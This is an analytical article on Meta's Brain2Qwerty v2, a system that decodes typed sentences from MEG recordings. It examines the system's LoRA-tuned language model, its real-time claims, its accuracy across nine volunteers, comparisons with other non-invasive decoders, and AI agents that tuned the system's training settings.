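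The LLM writes freely, so it can replace any part of the encoder's transcript with something that makes better sense. Brain2Qwerty v2 therefore combines two approaches that the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* distinguishes: transcribing exact words and reconstructing the meaning of a message. As a result, the system can correct the volunteers' own typing errors, an effect InfoQ calls unexpected. The first version's n-gram model sometimes did this too.

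The encoder makes far fewer errors on the sentences it was trained on than on new ones, which is a problem when training an LLM to correct its errors. In *Myovox*, the encoder's word error rate on its own training data was about 1 percent. An LLM trained on such clean text would learn to copy its input and be poorly prepared for real errors. *Myovox* therefore split the training sentences in half and decoded each half with an encoder trained only on the other, so that the LLM could train on realistic mistakes. Any system structured like Brain2Qwerty v2 needs this precaution or a substitute.

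Meta calls the whole system "end-to-end", probably meaning that every step from the brain signal to the sentence uses a trained network, because it contrasts its approach with hand-built procedures for detecting events in the signal. In machine learning, the term often means that developers train all the parts together, so that an error in the final output leads to adjustments all the way back to the first layer. That would be difficult here because the encoder passes on a string of definite characters, and the usual training method can't send small corrections back through a choice between letters.

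### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

An off-the-shelf LLM has not been trained on the output of a brain decoder, so Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune it on examples. Adjusting all four billion parameters would take a lot of computation. Doing so with only 22,000 sentences could also damage the model's general knowledge of English, which is the reason for using an LLM.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction. Most of an LLM's parameters are in large tables of numbers, or matrices, which multiply the vectors that pass through the network. LoRA replaces a matrix W with:

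W + BA

Training adjusts only B and A, which are much smaller matrices than W. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 2,560 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,560 columns. Together they contain about 82,000 numbers, or 1.25 percent as many as W. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can be added to W, but it can change the model's behaviour in only 16 independent directions. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

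According to *Text Without Typing*, the researchers trained a separate adapter for each of the nine volunteers and then averaged the adapters. This would make some sense, because each person's recordings lead to different errors. An adapter trained for one person may learn some things that apply to everyone, such as how to read the encoder's output, and others that apply only to that person. Averaging keeps a correction at full strength if all nine adapters share it, and shrinks it to a ninth if only one has it. The result would be a single language model that could serve a tenth person without further fine-tuning, although the encoder might still need training on that person's recordings.

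The averaging is less certain than the use of LoRA. *Myovox*, which draws on the paper independently, confirms that the LLM has a LoRA adapter but doesn't mention separate adapters or an average. The Decoder writes only that the researchers fine-tuned the model. Both accounts are consistent with *Text Without Typing*, but they don't confirm the averaging.

There are also two ways to average adapters, and they give different results. Averaging the products BA gives the true mean of the nine corrections. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and then multiplying the results, is more convenient because the adapter stays small. But it also mixes one person's B with another's A. With two volunteers, the result is:

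¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine halves of different adapters, which were not trained to work together. With nine volunteers, 72 of the 81 terms would be like this. Anyone reproducing the system would need to know which method the researchers chose, and could look for it in the training code Meta has released.

### The AI agents that tuned the system

A system like this has many settings besides its parameters, such as how fast each network learns, how large it is, and what instructions the LLM receives. Researchers usually choose these settings by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues gave part of this work to AI agents, programs in which an LLM uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Their abstract lists the agents as one of the three main ways AI made the system's performance possible.

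The Decoder reports that three agents worked independently of one another. All used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. Their task was to lower the error rate. Each agent could change the code, run experiments and use the resulting error rate to decide what to try next.

The agents came up with three changes that helped for all nine volunteers. All three were similar to techniques that researchers had used in other systems for years.

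Label smoothing makes the correct answers in training slightly less absolute. Normally the target is a probability of 1 for the right symbol and 0 for all others. Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the probability to all K possible symbols equally:

target = (1 − ε) × original target + ε / K

With 30 symbols and ε = 0.1, the target is about 0.903 for the right symbol and 0.003 for each of the others. Training with these targets doesn't reward the network for giving any symbol a probability of 1. This is useful with noisy data, because later stages have difficulty correcting a wrong letter if the network gave it a probability close to 1.

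Modality dropout randomly withholds one kind of input during training, which in Brain2Qwerty v2 is presumably either the characters or the word vectors. If the characters are always available and nearly perfect in training, the LLM can learn to copy them and ignore the vectors. Withholding the characters some of the time forces it to learn to use the vectors as well. This could also reduce the problem of overly clean training text.

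The agents also shortened the prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives along with its input. An LLM trained on thousands of examples of a single task hardly needs the task described, and a long prompt can distract it from the few dozen characters that matter.

With these changes, the agents beat a standard optimisation method "by a clear margin", according to The Decoder, which doesn't name the method or report the size of the gain or how much computing time each side had. This makes the result hard to interpret. A standard optimiser searches through settings that a person has listed in advance, such as learning rates between two limits. An agent that edits code can also add features the program lacks, such as label smoothing. The agents may therefore have won because they could make more kinds of changes or ran more experiments, rather than because they searched more effectively.

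If an agent tries hundreds of changes and keeps those that lower the error rate on a particular set of sentences, some of the changes it keeps will have helped by luck. The three changes worked for every volunteer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Scores on sentences not used in the search would be stronger evidence that the changes help.

The same agents failed when the researchers gave them an open-ended task. They rewrote large parts of the code, and most of the resulting computing jobs crashed. This probably happened largely because a job that crashes produces no error rate to learn from, and after many changes at once it is hard to tell which of them caused the crash. When an agent makes one small change to a working program, it gets a new error rate even if the change was a bad idea. The researchers concluded that the work depends on human researchers for now. They tested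 only one model, from early 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what later models can do.

Meta states that engineers selected the final training configurations by hand after the agents had explored the options. The resulting system reached a word error rate of 39 percent, but neither Meta's announcement nor the abstract gives the error rate that the engineers would have reached without the agents.

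## Does it work in real time?

Meta and some of the reporters who covered the release disagree about this. Meta's announcement describes Brain2Qwerty v2 as "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and the abstract by Zhang and colleagues refers to "real-time" MEG recordings. Road to VR also lists real-time decoding among the improvements over the first version. But The Decoder, whose report draws on the full paper, writes that the system has not yet reached real-time use. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says it cannot work in real time.

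The Decoder is the more reliable of the two sources. The Next Web also reports that the system needs the exact time of each key press, which was true only of the first version, and it gives the first version's error rates for MEG and EEG. It says there is no live output because a "full typing session" has to finish first, which seems to be based on the first version too. That is an exaggeration, since even the first version had to wait only for the end of a sentence.

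Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "real time", which can describe at least three different abilities:

| Ability | What it requires | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding from the brain signal so far | No key-press times, and no signal from later in the sentence | Works without key-press times, but apparently uses the later signal |
| Delayed decoding | The sentence appears shortly after the person finishes typing it | Plausible, but Meta has announced no measured delay |
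| Streaming | Words appear while the person is still typing | Not demonstrated |

All the published accuracy figures come from offline decoding, in which researchers process stored recordings after the experiment, so the computer has no deadline and can use any part of the recording. The main advance Zhang and colleagues demonstrate is that the system no longer needs the keyboard's log. All three abilities in the table require this, but it isn't enough to make the system work in real time.

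The abstract's wording is compatible with this. It uses "real-time" to describe the recordings, and MEG does track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Meta's announcement makes the stronger claim that the decoding itself is real-time, but it doesn't give a delay in seconds or describe a live trial.

### Working without the keyboard's log

According to Lévy and colleagues, the first version didn't run in real time because it processed whole sentences and needed segments of signal aligned with key presses. The second version doesn't need that alignment.

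Research on listeners shows how difficult decoding becomes without known timing. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025), a decoder used the known start time of each word to identify the words people were hearing from their MEG signals. Small random shifts in those times drastically reduced its accuracy. When the researchers withheld the times and merged repeated predictions, much as CTC does, the resulting sentences scored about the same as randomly selected words on most measures. Jayalath and Parker Jones call decoding without known start times a "substantially different and more difficult task".

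A word error rate of 39 percent without any key-press times is therefore impressive. Typing is probably easier to decode this way than listening, since each character involves a separate finger movement. In the first study, a simple classifier could tell left-hand from right-hand key presses with 74 percent accuracy from a single moment of MEG. It did best 40 milliseconds after the key press, so a decoder would need only a short delay to capture the most useful part of the signal.

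The system still seems to depend on outside information about when typing starts and stops. According to The Decoder, it reconstructs each sentence from the signal recorded during the typing phase. In the first study, a cue on the screen started that phase and the volunteer ended it by pressing the return key. A live system could keep the starting cue, but a paralysed user can't press return to mark the end.

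The alternative is to detect the boundaries from the brain signal, which is hard, at least in listeners. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) tested networks commonly used with EEG and MEG. They detected only 51 percent of sentence starts and correctly rejected 83 percent of the moments when no sentence was starting. Even with a simulated detector that scored 90 percent on both measures, the decoder got more than 80 percent of the speech sounds wrong. False alarms are probably part of the reason, because a detector that checks the signal ten times a second and wrongly reacts to a tenth of the moments when no sentence is starting raises about one false alarm every second.

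Brain2Qwerty's encoder might work better when nobody is typing, because it can output blanks. But if its training covered only typing phases, it has not been trained to ignore other movements, such as scratching an ear or reaching for a glass. The Decoder calls the new approach "asynchronous", meaning that characters can come at any time within the typing phase. Researchers on brain-computer interfaces often use the word for a system that also recognises when the user wants to communicate at all.

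### Does the decoder wait for the end of the sentence?

Brain2Qwerty v2 almost certainly uses later brain activity to predict earlier letters, which would keep it from decoding them in real time. The self-attention in a standard Conformer draws on the whole recording, so the prediction for the first letter can depend on activity from several seconds later. Streaming Conformers, built for speech recognition, use only the past and a fraction of a second of the future, but *Text Without Typing* mentions no such restriction in its description of Brain2Qwerty v2.

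The aligner could in principle work word by word, since it needs only the characters between two predicted spaces. The LLM is a bigger obstacle because it starts generating text only after it receives all the characters and word vectors. A developer could rerun it after every new word, but if all its training examples were complete sentences, it might treat "the train leaves" as a finished sentence or make up an ending. It could also change earlier words each time, so the text on the screen would keep shifting.

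Filtering can also use later parts of the signal. For the first version, Lévy and colleagues removed very slow drifts and fast noise with the default settings of MNE-Python, a standard software package for MEG. Its default filter computes each value as a weighted sum of readings from before and after that moment. With the limits they chose, the filter spans about 33 seconds, half of them after that moment, although the most distant readings have very little weight. Filters that use only past readings are routine in live systems, but they distort the signal differently, so the decoder would need retraining. Meta says the second version decodes "directly from raw brain signals", which may mean it needs less filtering.

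None of this rules out delayed decoding. Meta's announcement gives no processing time, but it can be roughly estimated. A language model with four billion parameters occupies about eight gigabytes at two bytes each, and the graphics processor has to read all of it to generate each token (a word or part of a word). A fast processor reads about two terabytes a second, so each token takes about four milliseconds and a short sentence takes less than a tenth of a second. Even if the software is several times slower and the encoder adds time, the sentence could plausibly appear within a second of the last key press.

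Most of the user's wait would come before that. The sentence "the train leaves at noon" takes nine and a half seconds to type. The user would finish "the" after about one second and see it at least eight seconds later.

Showing the words sooner would make the decoding less accurate. In the first version, the convolutional module alone got 52 percent of correctly typed characters wrong. Adding the transformer, which uses the rest of the sentence, reduced this to 38 percent. A streaming decoder would keep only the part of that improvement that comes from earlier characters. The results of *Myovox* suggest the loss could be large, although its whole-sentence encoder and its encoder limited to past input also differed in design.

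Replacing the LLM with an n-gram model would hurt accuracy less, raising the word error rate from 39 to 43 percent. An n-gram model needs only the preceding characters, so it can run as the text comes in. A system could show provisional text from the encoder and the n-gram model during typing, then replace it with the LLM's version at the end, much as dictation software revises a phrase after a pause. The provisional text would probably have an error rate above 43 percent, because that figure was measured with an encoder that apparently had access to the whole sentence.

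### What a live test would add

In both studies, volunteers typed without seeing any text, so the decoder's output could not influence them. A live user would see the decoder's mistakes and react to them, which could make the system more or less useful than its offline scores suggest.

The most obvious reaction is to correct a mistake. Suppose that a user corrects the text one character at a time and that the decoder recognises each key press, including the backspace, with probability p. A correct key press brings the text one step closer to the intended sentence. A wrong one adds a character that the user has to delete, which puts the text one step further away. On average, each key press therefore gains p − (1 − p) steps, so the number needed is:

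key presses per correct character = 1 / (2p − 1)

At 90 percent accuracy, the user needs 1.25 key presses per character. At 72 percent, roughly the accuracy of the second version's encoder, the user needs 2.3, and at 55 percent, 10. Below 50 percent, errors accumulate faster than the user can delete them. The first version's convolutional module, which gets 48 percent of correctly typed characters right, would fall just below this limit. Losing a few points of accuracy to streaming could therefore make a slow system unusable.

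Brain2Qwerty would also have to learn to recognize a backspace in the brain signal, because its training data probably contain few or no examples.

With delayed decoding, the user could instead accept or reject the whole sentence. The decoder got 28 percent of the best participant's sentences entirely right, so that person would need between three and four attempts per sentence on average if every attempt had the same chance of success. In practice, some sentences would fail repeatedly because they contain unusual words. But retyping a sentence gives the decoder a second recording of it. Jayalath and Parker Jones greatly reduced their word error rate by combining several recordings of every word, and a similar method might work for retyped sentences. Offline scores based on one recording per sentence don't measure any gain from combining recordings.

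Users can also adapt to a decoder. In 2009 the neuroscientists Steven Chase, Andrew Schwartz and Robert Kass compared two methods of controlling a cursor through implanted electrodes. One method was clearly more accurate on stored recordings, but its advantage shrank in live use because the subjects learned to compensate for the other method's consistent errors. A typist might similarly learn to press certain keys more deliberately. The LLM could make this harder, because when it replaces a whole word, the typist can't tell which finger movement the encoder misread.

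Seeing the text could also make the brain signal harder to decode, because it would bring back the eye movements that the first study's rotating square was meant to prevent. Noticing a mistake produces its own brain response and makes people hesitate. In the first study, the interval between key presses roughly doubled around typing errors, and the decoder got 65 percent of mistyped characters wrong, compared with 38 percent of correctly typed ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the letter the volunteer should have typed as the right answer, so the decoder was marked wrong if it identified the key the volunteer actually pressed.

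Two features of the offline tests also make the scores look better than live scores would. Lévy and colleagues removed every sentence with more than ten typing errors, which was less than 5 percent of the data, but a live system can't skip a user's worst sentences. They also divided the data by sentence rather than by recording session, so the training set included recordings made minutes before and after a test sentence. If a volunteer's head shifted in the helmet halfway through a session, the network could learn from both positions. A live system can learn only from earlier recordings. Jayalath and Parker Jones used a stricter method and kept each session entirely within the training, tuning or test data.

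Live decoding with MEG is possible in a simpler form. In *Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers*, volunteers spelled words by looking at flickering symbols on a screen. Each symbol flickered at its own rhythm, which newer, room-temperature sensors picked up from the brain. The screen showed the letters chosen so far and offered eight characters and a backspace. Each choice took two seconds, which allows at most 30 a minute, compared with 152 characters a minute in the first Brain2Qwerty study. Surgical implants have allowed faster live decoding. The dataset *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* includes the real-time output of a system that decodes attempted finger movements at up to 22 words a minute, with a word error rate of 1.6 percent.

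## How accurate is it, and how much does that depend on the person?

In offline tests, Brain2Qwerty v2 had an average word error rate of 39 percent across the nine volunteers, and 22 percent for the best one. In a seven-word sentence, that is almost three wrong words on average and about one and a half for the best volunteer. Seven words is a reasonable guess at the typical length, because the first study's sentences had five to eight words and the one test sentence The Decoder quotes from the second study has seven.

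### The other eight volunteers

Neither Meta's announcement nor the abstract by Zhang and colleagues gives the other eight people's scores. The mean across all nine was 39 percent, so those eight averaged about 41 percent, and the worst of them can't have done better than that.

The Decoder gives an example from the volunteer with the least accurate results. The sentence was "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only "not" is correct, so the word error rate for this sentence is 86 percent. This example is a complete failure, and that person's average error rate is presumably lower.

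*Text Without Typing* reports a median of 47.8 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 39. The median of nine scores is the fifth, so five people would have scores of 47.8 or higher, totaling at least 239. A mean of 39 implies a total of 351, so the other four would average at most 28 percent. The system would then work fairly well for four people and badly for five, and the worst score could be as high as 72 percent.

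A simpler explanation is that the median doesn't describe the complete system. It comes from a comparison between training on one person and training on all nine, which the researchers may have run on the encoder alone. The encoder's mean is 55 percent, and a few very poor scores could easily raise the mean that far above the median.

The first version also worked much better for some people than for others. *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that character error rates with MEG ranged from 18 percent for the best participant to 47 percent for the weakest.

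### Why some people might be easier to decode

The Decoder lists the "significant differences" between participants among the study's open questions. Neither the announcement nor the abstract explains these differences, though several causes are plausible.

One factor that affects accuracy is the position of the head. A conventional MEG helmet has a fixed size, so the distance between the brain and the sensors varies from person to person. The magnetic field of a small current weakens roughly with the square of that distance. If the part of the cortex that controls the fingers is four centimetres from the nearest sensors in one person and five in another, the second person's signal is about a third weaker, while the noise in the room is the same. The folds of the cortex also differ, so two people with equally active brains can produce fields of different strength.

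Typing skill could affect accuracy in two ways. A trained typist always presses a given key with the same finger, so each letter has a consistent movement. Someone who types with a few fingers uses each one for many letters and may press the same key with different fingers. Less skilled typists also make more mistakes, and the first version's decoder did much worse on mistyped characters. Volunteers in the second study typed sentences from memory after hearing them, so some errors could come from misremembering rather than from typing or decoding.

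Nine people are too few to separate these causes. A correlation between typing speed and accuracy, for example, would have to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Typing speed would then account for at least 44 percent of the variation in accuracy between people, and a weaker influence would probably go unnoticed. An outside group would have a better chance with the first study's open dataset, which it could use to compare the speed and typing errors of 19 MEG volunteers with the decoder's accuracy. With 19 people, a correlation of 0.46 would be significant.

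### What nine people can show

Each volunteer's score is fairly precise because it is based on many sentences. If the researchers set aside a tenth of each person's roughly 2,400 sentences for testing, as they did in the first study, chance would typically shift a score by no more than three or four points.

The average for people in general is much less certain. In a sample of nine from a bell curve, the best score is usually about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The best volunteer was 17 points better than the mean, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. That rough estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of about 30 to 48 percent. Recording more sentences from the same nine people would hardly narrow the interval.

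The 22 percent is also better than a typical result because it is the best of nine. A tenth volunteer from the same population who also recorded for ten hours would have only a one in ten chance of a better score.

Decoding would probably be less accurate for a new person without those ten hours, but the published scores don't show by how much, because all nine volunteers contributed training data. Results from people listening to speech suggest that the loss could be large. In *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, a reference system that chooses among 50 words is 26 percent accurate for a listener with some 80 hours of recordings. For 32 other listeners, with at most 40 minutes each, the better of two reference systems is 6 percent accurate, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The two results come from different networks, and finger movements may produce more similar signals in different people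 than listening does, so these figures don't establish how large the loss would be for typing.

### From words to whole sentences

For the best volunteer, the system decoded 28 percent of the sentences perfectly and 47 percent with at most one wrong word, according to The Decoder. Zhang and colleagues round the second figure to "half of the sentences" in their abstract, which is fair. Meta's announcement gives it as "more than half", which 47 percent doesn't support. Unless Meta used a different test run, 47 percent is the more reliable figure.

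These numbers also show whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose every word has the same 78 percent chance of being right, whatever happens to the words around it. For a sentence of n words:

P(no wrong words) = 0.78ⁿ

P(exactly one wrong word) = n × 0.22 × 0.78ⁿ⁻¹

The following table compares the results of these formulas with the best volunteer's actual sentences. (It ignores extra words, which also count as errors.)

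| | No wrong words | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 5 words | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Independent errors, 7 words | 18% | 35% | 48% |
| Independent errors, 9 words | 11% | 27% | 62% |
| Best volunteer | 28% | 19% | 53% |

The best volunteer's errors cluster in some sentences. If errors were independent, single-error sentences would be more common than perfect ones at any length from four words up, but they are less common. If the sentences are seven words long, the volunteer has many more perfect sentences than independent errors would produce, and only about half as many with a single error. If they are five words long, independent errors would produce the right share of perfect sentences, but 70 percent of sentences would have at most one error, and only 47 percent do.

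Word errors cluster partly because a missed space damages two words at once. If "at noon" becomes "atnoon", that counts as one substitution and one deletion. The quality of the recording probably also varies from sentence to sentence, for example when the volunteer moves or hesitates. The language model can add to the clustering because it can use context to repair one bad word among good ones, but may rewrite a sentence with several bad ones.

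It helps the user somewhat when errors cluster in a few sentences, because perfect sentences need no correction and retyping one badly garbled sentence may take less effort than fixing single words in several. *Myovox* describes a similar pattern in its decoder for facial muscle signals, which has a word error rate of 18.5 percent. Most sentences read cleanly, and a minority are badly mangled. The paper considers this accuracy useful to someone who can tolerate making corrections, but not yet trustworthy without supervision. Brain2Qwerty's error rate is slightly higher than Myovox's for its best volunteer and about twice as high for its average volunteer. Modern speech recognition, by comparison, gets about 5 percent of words wrong on clean audio.

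The announcement and the abstract give sentence-level results only for the best volunteer, for whom the system decoded 28 percent of sentences perfectly. At the average word accuracy of 61 percent, about 3 percent of seven-word sentences would be perfect if errors were independent (0.61⁷). The share would be higher if errors clustered in the same sentences, but for the average volunteer it was almost certainly far below 28 percent.

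### The comparison with 8 percent

Meta presents its 61 percent word accuracy as a significant improvement on the 8 percent of "other non-invasive methods". The 8 percent probably comes from *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a 2023 functional MRI study by Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin.

Tang's group had the same long-term goal as Meta. Physics World quotes Tang's hope that the technology could help people who have lost the ability to speak because of a stroke or a disease such as ALS. But in the group's experiment, volunteers listened to stories in a functional MRI scanner, each providing 16 hours of training data. The decoder used a language model to propose possible continuations of the text, predicted the brain response to each, and kept the continuations whose predicted responses best matched the recording.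 Because functional MRI is slow, the researchers aimed to recover the meaning of what people heard rather than the exact words. The same decoder also worked to some extent when people imagined speech or watched silent films.

Word error rate is a poor measure of a decoder designed to capture the gist of what someone hears, as the researcher Andy Matuschak points out in notes on the study. If the person hears "the train leaves at noon" and the decoder produces "our departure is around midday", the meaning is nearly right, but the word error rate is 100 percent. A typing decoder, by contrast, can use a separate finger movement for every letter, and its task is to reproduce the exact sentence. The jump from 8 to 61 percent therefore reflects changes in task, scanner and goal as well as any improvement in the decoding method.

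In Meta's defence, few better figures were available in June 2026. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* notes that systems for decoding speech without surgery have only recently achieved word error rates significantly better than chance. In November 2026, *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* still found high word error rates in listeners, even when the decoder received the exact start time of every word.

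The most informative comparison is with the first Brain2Qwerty, which used the same task and the same kind of scanner. The Next Web (2026) puts its word accuracy at "around 48 per cent". The article contains several mistakes about the two versions, but this figure is plausible because the second version's encoder alone gets 45 percent of words right and has nearly the same character error rate as the complete first version. If 48 percent is correct, the second version makes about a quarter fewer word errors on a harder task. That is solid progress, but a much smaller gain than a rise from 8 percent would be, and it doesn't match InfoQ's description of the new word error rate as nearly twice as good.

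| System | What the person does | Conditions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI study (2023) | Listens to stories | Aims for the gist | 92–94% |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones (MEG, 2026) | Listens to speech | 92 possible words, with known start times | 65.6% with one recording per word, 36.6% with five |
| First Brain2Qwerty (MEG) | Types | Known key-press times, 128 different sentences | About 52%, according to The Next Web |
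| Brain2Qwerty v2 (MEG) | Types | No key-press times, varied sentences | 39% on average, 22% for the best person |
| *Myovox* (facial muscles, 2026) | Speaks aloud | One speaker, large vocabulary | 18.5% |

Jayalath and Parker Jones reported the strongest recent result for heard speech, after Meta's announcement. They used about 80 hours of recordings from a single listener, so their result shows what is possible with an exceptional amount of data from one person, whereas Meta's 39 percent is an average over nine people.

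Meta's phrase "other non-invasive methods" is also too broad. Electrodes on the face need no surgery either, and they have produced far better results than 8 percent. *Myovox* cites MONA LISA, a 2024 system that decodes speech from facial muscles with a word error rate of 3.7 percent for words spoken aloud and 12.2 percent for words mouthed silently. These systems record muscle activity instead of brain activity, so they can only help people who still have some control of their face.

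## How much of a decoded sentence comes from the brain, and how much from the language model?

The encoder of Brain2Qwerty v2 gets 45 percent of words right without a separate language model, and the complete system gets 61 percent right. By this count, about three quarters of the correct words come from the encoder. This split is rough because the encoder has learned some English from its training sentences, and the LLM receives information from the brain recording as well as the encoder's text.

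### Three decoders compared

Zhang and colleagues tested the new encoder alone, with an n-gram model, and with the aligner and the LLM. The Decoder gives the average error rates:

| Decoder | Character error rate | Word error rate | Semantic error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% | Higher than with the LLM |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 26% | 43% | Higher than with the LLM |
| Encoder, aligner and LLM | 31% | 39% | Lowest of the three |

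The Decoder reports that the complete system had the lowest semantic error rate, but doesn't give figures. The 43 percent figure is for the new encoder combined with the old kind of language model, not for the complete first version.

Most of the improvement in word accuracy doesn't require an LLM. The n-gram model lowers the word error rate by 12 points, compared with 16 for the LLM. A model this simple can do so well only if many of the encoder's wrong words are off by only a letter or two.

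The encoder's own 45 percent also reflects some knowledge of English. A network that processes a whole sentence at once can learn which letters and words tend to follow one another, and use this where the signal is unclear. Jayalath and Parker Jones suspect this happened in a decoder for heard speech. When they assembled sentences from separately recorded words, the part of the network that combined the words had little to use except regularities in word order. They describe this part as "effectively acting as an implicit language model".

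### Why words improve while characters get worse

The LLM's training rewards complete, fluent sentences. If the encoder's text is nearly right, the LLM repairs it, fixing a whole word by changing one or two letters. If the text is poor, the LLM may replace it with a fluent sentence that has little to do with the original. This can add many wrong letters but few wrong words, because most of the words were already wrong.

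Suppose a volunteer types "the train leaves at noon" and "cars are not allowed on this road", which total 57 characters and 12 words. The encoder gets one letter wrong in "train" and one in "leaves", but makes 12 character errors in the cars sentence, damaging every word except "not". The LLM repairs the train sentence but turns the other into "had she not fallen down the stairs". The stairs sentence is the real output for the least accurate volunteer, but the encoder's errors are invented.

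| | Character errors | CER | Word errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2 + 12 = 14 | 25% | 2 + 6 = 8 | 67% |
| With the LLM | 0 + 18 = 18 | 32% | 0 + 6 = 6 | 50% |

The n-gram model has the lowest character error rate because it makes only local changes. It can replace an unlikely letter with a likelier one, but it can't write a new sentence, so a badly garbled passage stays about as garbled as before. The Decoder writes that this model "rarely produces a real word", which can't be literally true, since 57 percent of its words are correct.

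The sentence about the stairs has six of seven words wrong, but it is closer to the typed sentence than chance would explain. Its character error rate is about 55 percent, whereas two unrelated English sentences of this length would typically differ by roughly 75 percent. "Allowed" and "fallen" both contain "all", "down" contains the letters of "on" in the right order, and "this" and "the" both begin with "th". The LLM probably received a few correct letters among many wrong ones and produced a familiar kind of sentence that fit them.

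Meta describes the LLM as "bridging the gap between noisy brain recordings and coherent language". It does, but coherence is not evidence that the sentence is correct, because an LLM trained to write fluent sentences will tend to write one even when the recording contains almost no usable information.

### Errors that look like correct sentences

If the encoder's text read "cars ate nor alloeed on thia road", anyone could see that the decoding had gone wrong, and most people could guess the original. A fluent error shows no sign of being wrong. The typist would recognise the decoded sentence about the stairs as an error if they could see the screen and had time to read it, but the person they were talking to would have nothing to compare it with and might go and look for someone who had fallen.

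Small fluent errors are probably more dangerous, because even the user can overlook them. If someone typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system wrote "now" instead of "not", one wrong letter would reverse the meaning. The sentence would still have a CER of 3 percent and a WER of 14 percent, better than the best volunteer's average.

According to The Decoder, the researchers consider the word and semantic error rates more relevant than the character error rate because communication depends on meaning. This is reasonable for a typical sentence. But the averages treat errors a reader would notice the same as errors a reader wouldn't, and an automatic measure of meaning may miss the worst cases. Such measures often compare vectors produced by a language model, and these vectors tend to be similar for sentences that share most of their words, even if only one contains "not".

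As a precaution, the system could show the encoder's text beside the LLM's sentence, or mark any sentence where the two differ greatly. This would help users catch a wholesale replacement like the one about the stairs, but not an error like "now" for "not", where the two texts might differ by one letter or agree completely.

### What the LLM gains from the brain recording

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They withheld the aligner's word vectors from the LLM, leaving it only the encoder's characters. *Myovox* reports that this text-only LLM was about six points better than the encoder alone, which puts its word error rate at about 49 percent. The complete system's rate is 39 percent, so the word vectors account for roughly ten of the sixteen points by which the LLM improves on the encoder.

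The LLM helps less than half as much without the word vectors, which come from the brain recording. This is the best available evidence that the LLM does more than correct spelling.

The text-only LLM also did worse than the n-gram model, at 49 percent against 43, although it models English far better. This is probably because the n-gram model received more information about the signal. If the second study used the n-gram model as the first did, its search could take into account that two letters were almost equally likely, while the text-only LLM received only the likelier one.

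*Myovox* adds that Zhang and colleagues concluded that the encoder's quality dominates the final result and that improving it is the priority. Their figures support this, since everything the LLM receives from the recording has passed through the encoder. *Myovox* also argues that adding a language model to a weak encoder yields only a "single-digit number of WER points". That is true of the text-only LLM and of the complete system's four-point gain over the n-gram model, but the n-gram model yields 12 points and the complete system 16.

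There may also be room for improvement after the encoder. *Myovox* reaches the same conclusion about its own decoder for facial muscle signals, in which an LLM chooses among candidate sentences or corrects them. The decoder's word error rate is 18.5 percent, but it would have been 9.3 percent if the best candidate had always been chosen, so about half of the errors come from the choice of sentence. Jayalath and Parker Jones likewise found that their system had often generated a better sentence than the one it selected.

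### When the output is better than the typing

In the first study, one volunteer was supposed to type "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) but typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". Compared with the intended sentence, the typing has a CER of 32 percent and a WER of 100 percent. Brain2Qwerty decoded the intended sentence perfectly.

Lévy and colleagues present this as an example of the language model correcting a typist's errors. In all ten errors, the volunteer hit the key immediately to the left of the correct one: k for l, u for i, i for o, y for u and o for p. The right hand types all of these keys, so it was probably resting one key too far to the left. If so, the fingers made nearly the same movements as usual and the brain signal looked much as it usually does for the intended letters, so the decoder may have had less to correct than the errors in the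 typed text suggest.

Another volunteer's attempt at the same sentence is easier to interpret, because Lévy and colleagues give the output of each module:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Typed by the volunteer | EL BEMEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESFOS |
| Convolutional module alone | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII |
| With the transformer | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO |
| With the n-gram model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS |

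The volunteer typed m instead of n and f instead of g. The transformer's text already has the intended n and g, before the n-gram model is applied. The transformer uses the whole sentence as context, so it could have learned from the training data which letters are likely there. The part of the system that is supposed to read the brain signal therefore also corrects some of the text towards normal Spanish.

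The scores treat the intended sentence as the correct answer, even where the volunteer mistyped it. In the first study, typing errors made up 3.9 percent of key presses and affected 65 percent of the sentences. A decoder that identified every key press correctly would therefore have had a CER of about 4 percent and got only 35 percent of the sentences entirely right. The intended sentence is the right standard for someone who wants to communicate, but a score based on it measures the brain signal and the language model together. A good language model can make that score better than perfect detection of the key presses would.

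### How timing can inflate a score

A decoder can also score well by using information that comes from neither the brain nor a language model. The clearest case is the timing clue that Jayalath and Parker Jones, at the University of Oxford, found in the method from *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* and described in an analysis published in September 2026.

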